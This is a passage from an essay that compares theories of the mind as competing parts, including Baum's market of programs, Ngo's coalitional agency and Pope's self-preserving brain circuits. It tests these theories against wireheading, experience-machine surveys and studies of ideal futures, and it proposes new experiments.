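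Contracts between people also depend on courts. If the leisure part gives up Wednesday in return for Saturday, nothing obvious stops the study part from taking Saturday too. Ainslie's precedents could help, since a broken promise makes the next one less believable, but they work best for promises that a person makes often. Parts might also hide how much they want something. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale takes place.

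### An economy of small programs

Members of a market don't need to agree on everything in advance, because they can pay each other as they go. In 1996 the computer scientist Eric Baum, drawing on John Holland's earlier work, proposed a model of mind as a "laissez-faire economy of idiots". The idiots are small programs that each recognise certain situations, perform certain actions and have some money. At every step, the highest bidder buys control of the whole system. It pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, keeps any reward that follows, and sells control to the next buyer. Programs that run out of money disappear, and successful ones produce altered copies of themselves.

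Baum thought earlier systems had failed because their programs could profit at each other's expense, so he imposed two rules. The first is that everything has an owner, so no program can act without paying for control. The second is that money is conserved, so it enters only as reward from outside, and programs can't make money by passing payments in a circle.

Suppose finishing an old exam paper brings a reward of 10. One program opens the paper and another finishes it. The opener pays 4 for control and sells it for 7, while the finisher pays 7 and collects 10, so each makes 3. A third program reaches for the phone, which brings a reward of 2. To interrupt once the paper is open, it would have to bid more than 7, so it would lose more than 5. If it could take control without paying, it would make 2 every time and the other programs would go broke.

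The design worked well on some hard problems. In 2000 Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that their economy had learned to solve almost all random block-stacking puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved only those with stacks of at most eight blocks.

However, Baum's programs share a standard of success from the start, because they all need money and all the money comes from one reward. The price of control reflects how much each program's action contributes to that reward, much as Sutton and Barto's learner passes predicted reward back from each step to the one before. A market like this can coordinate parts with different skills, but it could not reconcile a part that wants good marks with one that wants company unless something had already set how much money each goal earns. No one has found a signal in the brain that circuits earn, save and pay to each other.

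### Coalitions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, draws on several of these ideas in a theory called *coalitional agency*. In a 2025 essay he proposed treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with goals of their own, which need not add up to a single maximiser. The coalition should make decisions in ways that give its members little reason to lie about what they want, and he suggests auctions, prediction markets and voting as possible sources of such methods. The theory is still a sketch, and it has to deal with a result that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule has three or more possible winners and leaves nothing to chance, it either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

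In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) work out mathematically when every member of a coalition can benefit. They focus mainly on artificial networks but describe humans as the standard example of agents made up of conflicting drives.

In this model, a part is a set of probabilities over possible outcomes, which represent both what the part expects and what it favours. Its satisfaction with an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Combining two parts with equal weight means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root, and rescaling the results so they add up to 100%. The table shows how this could work for the student.

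| Evening | Work part | Company part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study group | 90% | 90% | 93.8% |
| Library | 9% | 1% | 3.1% |
| Bar | 1% | 9% | 3.1% |

If the work part alone controlled the student, she would choose according to its percentages, and its average satisfaction would be −0.358. In the combined mind, its average satisfaction rises to −0.318. The company part gains the same amount, because the student is more likely to do what both parts like best.

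Lee and colleagues prove several general results about such combinations:

- With only two outcomes, two parts that differ can't both gain, and neither can gain without the other losing. If one part gives studying 90% and the other gives it 80%, the combined figure falls in between, so the keener part loses.
- With three or more outcomes, any number of parts can all gain if their probabilities are suitable.
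- If the whole simply averages the parts' probabilities, no part can gain without another losing. Averaging amounts to picking a part at random and letting it decide, which is roughly how the programs in Sotala's robot share the workspace.
- Some collections of parts are incompatible, so that at least one loses whatever their weights.
- A person can gain from joining a group while one of her own parts loses. Someone might benefit from working with a productive team, for example, although the part of her that wants sleep does not.

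Parts seem to need a lot of agreement for all of them to gain from combining. If the work part gave the three evenings 60%, 30% and 10%, and the company part gave them 60%, 10% and 30%, both would still prefer the study group. But combining would lower each part's average satisfaction from −0.898 to −0.966.

The gains also depend on an assumption about what a part does when it has control. In the model, the work part sometimes sends the student to the bar even when nothing opposes it. If it always chose its favourite option, its satisfaction would be −0.105, and no coalition could improve on that. Parts of one brain also can't leave to run a body of their own, so it is more natural to compare a coalition with deadlock, as in Nash's theory, than with sole control.

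Lee and colleagues also show that any set of probabilities can come from any number of different parts, as long as there are at least two. So being able to divide someone's behaviour into parts is no evidence that she has them. They acknowledge that the model covers only a finite list of outcomes at a single moment, and that its parts need not correspond to circuits that anyone could identify or even interpret.

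### When new parts form

People keep acquiring values, so a settlement has to last when new parts join. Suppose the student takes up singing and gains a new part that values music. The bar has live bands, so this part gives it 3, the split evening 1 and the library 0. Added to the original totals, these scores put the bar ahead with 12, against 11 each for the split evening and the library. The new part cares much less than the old ones, but it decides the evening because the original totals were close.

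If every part had a veto, a mind that kept adding parts would become steadily more stuck, because each new part could block more changes but couldn't allow any that another part had blocked. People may get more set in their ways as they age, but someone with hundreds of values and a veto for each could hardly act at all. Contracts between the parts don't solve this, because they bind only the parts that made them.

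Lee and colleagues show that if a person's pattern of choice can be divided into parts that all gain, so can any pattern close enough to it. But their proof adjusts the parts to fit the new pattern, so the original parts may not remain satisfied. They also show that if one part gains influence while behaviour hardly changes, either parts that pull the same way must lose influence or a part that pulls the other way must gain some. A student who resolves to care more about her work but behaves much as before may therefore have strengthened a part that opposes the work as well as the part that favours it.

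In Pope's account, old circuits protect themselves by examining a new value before they accept it. That might work for utilitarianism, which people usually encounter as an argument. It is less likely to work for values that come from reward, since people don't review the implications of falling in love before it happens. New situations can also upset a settlement between old values. Someone who confined utilitarianism to charity might become the treasurer of a wasteful charity and realise that she could quietly move its money to a better one. Her earlier settlement doesn't cover this decision, because both values now apply to it.

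People tend to underestimate how much the values they have settled on will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported on the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change relatively little in the next ten. Some may have exaggerated their past changes, but feeling that your values are settled is only weak evidence that they are.

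Researchers could learn more by following people through an event that reliably creates a strong new value, such as the birth of a first child. They would measure how much work a person will give up for an evening with friends, before the birth and a few years after it. If the brain adds up scores with fixed weights, the new value should compete with both work and friendship but not change how much of one the person will trade for the other. This would match the virtual room, where people gave each aim a weight that did not depend on the others. If the parts bargain as Nash described, the trade-off should shift in favour of whichever old value has lost more to the child. The researchers would have to allow for an evening out being worth more to anyone who rarely gets one.

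## What the models predict about the futures people want

Pope thinks that competition between parts of the mind also shapes what people hope for in the distant future. In his April 2022 answer to the question *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, he argues that if brain circuits promote their own use, people will want futures that keep their present *distribution of cognition*, meaning the kinds of thinking and experiencing they do and how often they do each.

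Several predictions follow:

- People are reluctant to lose any familiar thing for good, even clouds. The reluctance grows with the thing's complexity and with how often they meet it, because the brain builds more circuits for such things.
- People want to go on seeing sunsets. A sunset that nobody sees keeps no circuit in use, so it isn't enough that sunsets exist.
- People hesitate a little even over a future without war or pain, because they have circuits for dealing with those too. Pope adds that the rest of a person's values can easily outweigh this hesitation.
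- People refuse wireheading. Pope regards values as learned strategies for getting reward, and a brain that got far more reward from an electrode would have no reason to keep the old strategies.
- People recoil from a future of maximal happiness. Most of what a mind does now is something other than feeling happy, and such a future would leave no room for it.

Pope presents these as explanations of reactions that he expects his readers to recognise. He cites no surveys.

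### A sum over circuits

Pope gives no formula either, but one can reconstruct his idea as a sum. A person's objection to a future is

Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ),

taken over all the circuits she would use less than she does now. Here uᵢ is the share of days on which she uses circuit i at present, vᵢ is the share in the future she is imagining, and wᵢ is the circuit's influence on her choices. The table uses made-up numbers for the student and gives every circuit an influence of 1.

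| Thing | Circuits | Share of days in use now | Objection to losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with friends | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Music | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Pain | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Sunsets | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

If she moved underground, her objection over sunsets would be 2, the same as if the sun had stopped setting. Her objection to ending pain is 10, so if her other values favour ending it by 60, she wants it to end but hesitates slightly. Her objection to an electrode that kept her in constant bliss and left her no use for anything in the table would be 152.

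The prediction depends on the sum counting only losses. If gains counted too, and the student replaced her sunsets with music, she would use her 100 music circuits on 42% of days instead of 40%. Those circuits would gain 100 × 0.02 = 2, which cancels the loss from giving up sunsets. If a brain always has about the same number of circuits in use, gains and losses would cancel like this for every possible future, and she would have no reason to prefer the present mix.

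There are decent reasons for leaving out the gains. A circuit she already uses often will survive anyway, and circuits for things she has never met don't exist yet, so they can't influence her. But the first reason makes it less clear why frequency should matter. A circuit she uses daily and one she uses monthly might both survive now, and both would be at risk if she never used them again. Pope would have to answer that frequent contact builds more circuits, or stronger ones.

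It is also unclear why a circuit would react to an imagined future. The argument from pruning favours circuits that have kept themselves in use, for example by taking the student up a hill at dusk. But brains don't prune circuits for failing to react to an imagined world without sunsets. To explain a reaction to the distant future, Pope needs circuits that can recruit a person's planning ability for their own benefit, which is a form of the agency claim. Otherwise, the student's reluctance may only show that she likes sunsets and expects to miss them.

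### Expectations from the other theories

Minsky's agencies have no stake in their own survival, so his theory gives no reason to preserve the present mix of agencies for its own sake. It suggests that people judge distant futures by the ideals they absorbed as children. A student whose mother admired hard work should then dislike a future of effortless pleasure more than a student whose family prized enjoyment would. Minsky's evolutionary explanation of why we can't switch off hunger or pain might also explain why we can't switch on pleasure, but it doesn't explain why we would refuse such a switch if a surgeon offered it.

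On Ainslie's theory, a person could sincerely reject an electrode that she would get next year and accept one that was ready now. In *Breakdown of Will* he also argues that rewards people can give themselves at will tend to go stale, because people take them too early, like someone who skips to the end of a detective story. People therefore look for obstacles and surprises. This is a good reason to doubt that a life of easy pleasures would stay rewarding, though an electrode might avoid the staleness by acting on the reward system directly. The theory doesn't predict that a complex thing will be harder to give up than a simple one that is equally rewarding.

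A single valuation could include any tastes, so by itself it predicts nothing about sunsets. If the valuation scored only pleasure, the student should welcome the electrode, but if it had learned to value her friends, she should refuse to leave them for the electrode. Byrnes's version predicts that the wording of the offer will matter, because the valuation grades whole thoughts. "Endless joy" and "myself in a tank with wires in my head" could get very different grades even if they describe the same future.

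A theory of parts can also explain the refusal without self-preserving circuits. Another answer to *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* builds on Sotala's idea that subsystems of the mind each serve some need. On this view, a person can adopt a *life goal* because it meets her needs, then come to identify with the goal more than with the needs. If the student's goal is to cure a disease, a machine that gives her the satisfaction of having cured it is no use to her. This explains why people turn down pleasure, but not why anyone would hesitate to end war.

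### Variety, curiosity, the status quo and existing value

Readers of Pope's answer soon suggested simpler explanations. One thought that people learn early in life to value diversity because a range of tools and foods is useful. The same reader also suggested that curiosity could explain this preference. If the brain looks for observations it can learn from, it will dislike a future that offers nothing new.

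Another possibility is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, the philosopher Dan Weijers (2013) links it to the same dislike of losses that may have led Knetsch's students to keep their mugs. He writes that a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain. Suppose the student's present life is worth 60 to her and a new one would be worth 100. Losing her present life would then count as a loss of 120, which outweighs the gain of 100, so she stays.

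Pope's mechanism might be one cause of this bias, but it can't be the only one, because the bias also affects choices about electricity contracts, and few people can have many circuits devoted to those. Weijers describes a 1991 study by Raymond Hartman and colleagues, who offered electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a reliable, expensive supply and the other a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their own, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

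The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought some reluctance to change is reasonable. In an essay published in 2011, after his death, he argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better. He thought that valuing a thing partly means valuing that particular thing, not just the amount of value it contains. He also defended personal attachments, such as his own to an old pencil eraser.

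All of these explanations give people some reason to refuse an electrode, so we can't tell from the refusal alone which is right. They make different predictions in other cases.

| Change | Pope | Useful variety | Curiosity | Status quo bias | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally varied new things replace all familiar ones | Strong reluctance | Indifference | Approval | Reluctance | Reluctance if the old things were good |
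| A perfect copy replaces a loved painting | Indifference | Indifference | Indifference | Slight reluctance | Reluctance |
| War ends for ever | Slight hesitation | Approval | Approval | Slight hesitation | Approval |
| A complex thing disappears, rather than a simple one that people like equally | More reluctance | No difference | More reluctance if there is more left to learn | No difference | No difference |

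### Wireheading in practice

In the discussion of Pope's answer, one reader thought that refusing to wirehead could be simple prudence, since someone lying in bed with an electrode is vulnerable and may end up with less pleasure than if she had stayed alert. Pope replied that the offer still seems wrong even if we imagine an artificial intelligence that guarantees enormous pleasure forever. The reader answered that curiosity would still count against it. Another reader made a point that seems stronger, that prudence isn't most people's actual reason for refusing. People who would refuse to kill one person for organs that could save ten aren't usually calculating the effects on society either.

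Researchers have tested this more directly in animals. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate certain areas of their brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved.

In at least one similar human case, described by Russell Portenoy and colleagues in 1986, doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also gave her erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

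Pope could explain both parts of her behaviour. On this account, her existing values led her to resist the electrode when she thought ahead, but stopped guiding her once it was giving her more reward than they were. But Ainslie's theory predicts the same reversal from delay alone, and the electrode could also take over a single valuation that learns from reward. The rat experiments are even less informative about Pope's prediction, because the rats could not foresee what the lever would do to them.

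### Would you plug in?

Most of the evidence about people concerns an imaginary device. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) describes a machine that could give you any experience you desired, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He expected most people to refuse it and took this to show that they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

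Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked first-year students in New Zealand whether they would connect to Nozick's machine. Most refused, but not always for the reasons Nozick had in mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some mentioned their responsibilities to others.

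In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he asked undergraduates to imagine a stranger at the door telling them that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could either stay in it or return to reality. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

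Weijers tried to remove the bias towards either the machine or reality. In his version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences have been in the machine. People were asked what would be best for Boris. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Richard Rowland objected that this doesn't test whether reality matters, because people may value reality but value pleasure more. He changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

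| Survey | Situation | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's offer, for oneself | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, reality unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in either | 81 | 10% |

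De Brigard concluded that people mostly prefer the life they have, whether or not it is real. He repeats the argument in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) and also cites people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. His groups were small, and he didn't test Nozick's own version, so the comparison with Weijers's students is rough.

The reversed versions don't distinguish Pope's explanation from status quo bias. If the student had spent her whole life in a machine, she would have built all her circuits there, and she would no longer use many of them if she left for an unfamiliar reality. So Pope should expect her to stay, as De Brigard does. The gap between prison and Monaco shows that people also care a great deal about how pleasant the alternative is, which is consistent with both explanations.

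Asking people to choose for somebody else doesn't distinguish Pope's account from a preference for the status quo either. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* mentions people who reject the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Pope's account can explain this, because the stranger's move threatens none of the adviser's own circuits. So could a preference for the status quo, since the move leaves the adviser's own life unchanged. People also often recommend things to others that they would be too nervous to try themselves.

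Rowland's result is more useful. If life in the machine feels the same as life outside, Boris will do the same kinds of thinking and experiencing in either, so his circuits lose nothing if he moves in. Yet 73 of 81 people wanted him to choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection, replying that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting indifference, and that indifferent people should have split about evenly. His reply is fair, but a very slight preference for reality would have produced the same answers as a strong one.

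So on Pope's theory, the experience machine is quite different from wireheading. An electrode that produced nothing but bliss would make most of the student's circuits useless, while an experience machine could give her the same friends, exams and rainy Wednesdays she has now and keep every circuit in use. If she still refused, her reason would have to be something other than keeping her present distribution of cognition, such as wanting her friends to be real. This doesn't refute Pope, who never claimed that self-preservation explains everything people value, but it means that surveys like Nozick's support his theory less than they first seem to.

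### Friends, pills and pure pleasure

Philosophers have since changed the offer in ways that bear on Pope's prediction. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that people who left De Brigard's machine would lose everyone they knew. Weijers tested how much this matters and reported the results in workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He asked 140 Americans about a machine that offered a much more enjoyable life with convincing versions of the people they knew, and 42% thought they should accept. He then asked 101 others to suppose that all their family and friends had already left for machines of their own, and 68% thought they should accept.

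Pope's account fits this result well. Once her friends have gone, the student can keep using the circuits she has for their company only by entering the machine. But the result fits equally well if she cares about her friends themselves, because she has less to stay for after they leave. Status quo bias is also weaker, since her old life is over whatever she does.

Weijers also found that people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more willing to enter the first machine. Each step up the depression scale went with about 42% lower odds of staying out. A wish for relief explains this better than the idea that circuits want to stay in use. However, he tested many personal characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so the pattern may be partly chance.

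When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. A pill that makes life more enjoyable leaves the student's friends, her music and her degree in place, so Pope should predict a weaker objection. Nearly every other explanation should predict the same, because a pill also keeps her in touch with reality and is much less strange than a tank.

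*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Kelly Inglis, 2021) comes closest to testing his prediction about maximal happiness. It describes a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future, a lower figure than in any of the surveys of ordinary experience machines described above. We would expect this if people object to losing nearly all of their present thinking, but the question also differs in other ways. It concerns all of humanity, so people may be giving a moral judgement, and pure pleasure involves no variety, nothing to learn and none of the existing things that Cohen wanted to keep.

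A fairer comparison would offer several groups the same amount of pleasure, for themselves only, but vary how much of ordinary mental life came with it. One machine might keep all of it, another only music and conversation, and another none. Pope predicts that fewer people will accept the offer as more of ordinary mental life is removed. To rule out a liking for variety as the explanation, researchers would also need to offer a machine with a full range of entirely new experiences.

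### Less than perfect lives

Another way to find out what futures people want is to ask them to design one. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested the *maximization principle*, the assumption that people want as much as possible of anything good once practical limits are gone. They asked 2,392 people in one study and 6,239 in another to choose their ideal levels of things such as happiness, freedom, health and intelligence.

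Many people wanted well below the maximum. Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?* gives 70–80% of the maximum as the typical ideal. Even people promised eternal youth chose a median lifespan of only 120 years. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but not extraordinary. Hornsey told Medical Xpress (2018) that people's ideas of perfection include "both light and dark".

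That sounds like Pope's hesitation over ending pain. If complete happiness would leave the student's circuits for worry and disappointment idle, she might choose a little less. But people could choose moderate levels for many other reasons. They might think constant happiness would make them complacent, or that 100% sounds unrealistic even in a perfect world.

Hornsey and colleagues also found that people in holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, chose ideal levels for themselves that were almost 9% lower than those chosen elsewhere. Ideals for society did not differ in this way. This suggests that beliefs about what makes a good person or a good life influence the answers. Pope's account doesn't predict the lower personal ideals unless people in those countries also have a different mix of experiences now, which the study did not measure.

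The answer about lifespan is awkward for Pope. Extra centuries of youth would keep all of the student's present circuits in use for longer, so circuits that could foresee this should strongly favour the extra centuries. If Pope replies that circuits don't look that far ahead, it is hard to see why they would object to a distant future without sunsets.

Surveys about the *psychologically rich life* are more relevant to variety and curiosity. Such a life is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. In 2020 Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries whether they would rather have a happy life, a meaningful one or a psychologically rich one. Between about 7% and 17% chose the psychologically rich one, depending on the country. The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted. About 28% of the Americans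 and 35% of the Koreans said that undoing it would have made their lives psychologically richer.

When people have to choose, only a minority prefer variety to happiness. This makes it less likely that a taste for variety or novelty explains why most people reject a blissful future. It gives Pope's account little support, though. A rich life would add new experiences as well as keep old ones, and if somebody with a dull life wants a rich one, she wants her distribution of cognition to change. His account would gain some support if people mostly chose the kind of life they already had, but status quo bias also predicts that.

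### A test with invented animals

Pope's most distinctive prediction is that people will be more reluctant to lose complex, familiar things than simple, unfamiliar ones they like just as much. It is difficult to hold liking fixed when testing this. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people come to like unfamiliar words and symbols more as they see them more often, and Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of later experiments found a larger effect for complex images than for simple ones. People may therefore be more reluctant to lose complex, familiar things only because they have come to like them more.

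Researchers could avoid this problem with a computer game about invented animals. Some animals would do one simple thing, while others would have elaborate habits that take time to follow. For each player, the computer would randomly choose which animals to show on half of the days and which to show on a tenth. After two months, players would rate how much they liked each animal, then say how much money they would want in return for never meeting it again. The researchers would compare these amounts only between animals that the same player liked equally.

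If a simple animal uses 10 circuits and a complex one uses 40, the formula for Pope's account gives the objections below, shown with what two of its rivals predict.

| Animal | Share of days met | Pope | Curiosity | Status quo bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.1 | 1 | Low price | Same price for all |
| Simple | 0.5 | 5 | Lowest price | Same price for all |
| Complex | 0.1 | 4 | Highest price | Same price for all |
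| Complex | 0.5 | 20 | Lower than if rarely met | Same price for all |

A second offer would let the animal live on in other people's games, but the player would never see it again. If she cares only about her own use of the animal, she should want as much compensation as before, just as the student should object equally to a world without sunsets and to a life underground. Someone who thinks as Cohen does should want less, because the valuable animal would still exist. To test for a learned taste for variety, the researchers could replace an animal with a new one that was just as complex and just as different from the rest. A player who cares only about variety should accept the swap without compensation.

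The game should also include animals that players dislike, since Pope's strangest prediction is about war and pain. The researchers would let players pay to get rid of these animals, and check whether a player paid less to lose the complex, familiar ones than others she disliked equally. Curiosity could explain this for an animal she had hardly begun to understand, but not for one whose habits she could already predict perfectly. Status quo bias could make her somewhat reluctant to lose any of them, but wouldn't explain why she was more reluctant to lose the complex ones.

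Players might also keep an animal because they had worked to understand it, so some players should only watch while the game explains its habits. If complexity and exposure still made no difference once liking was equal, Pope's account of the futures people want would lose its main advantage over the simpler explanations. If both made a difference, that would be evidence that people favour keeping their present mix of thinking, though a single valuation with a learned preference for the familiar could produce the same prices.
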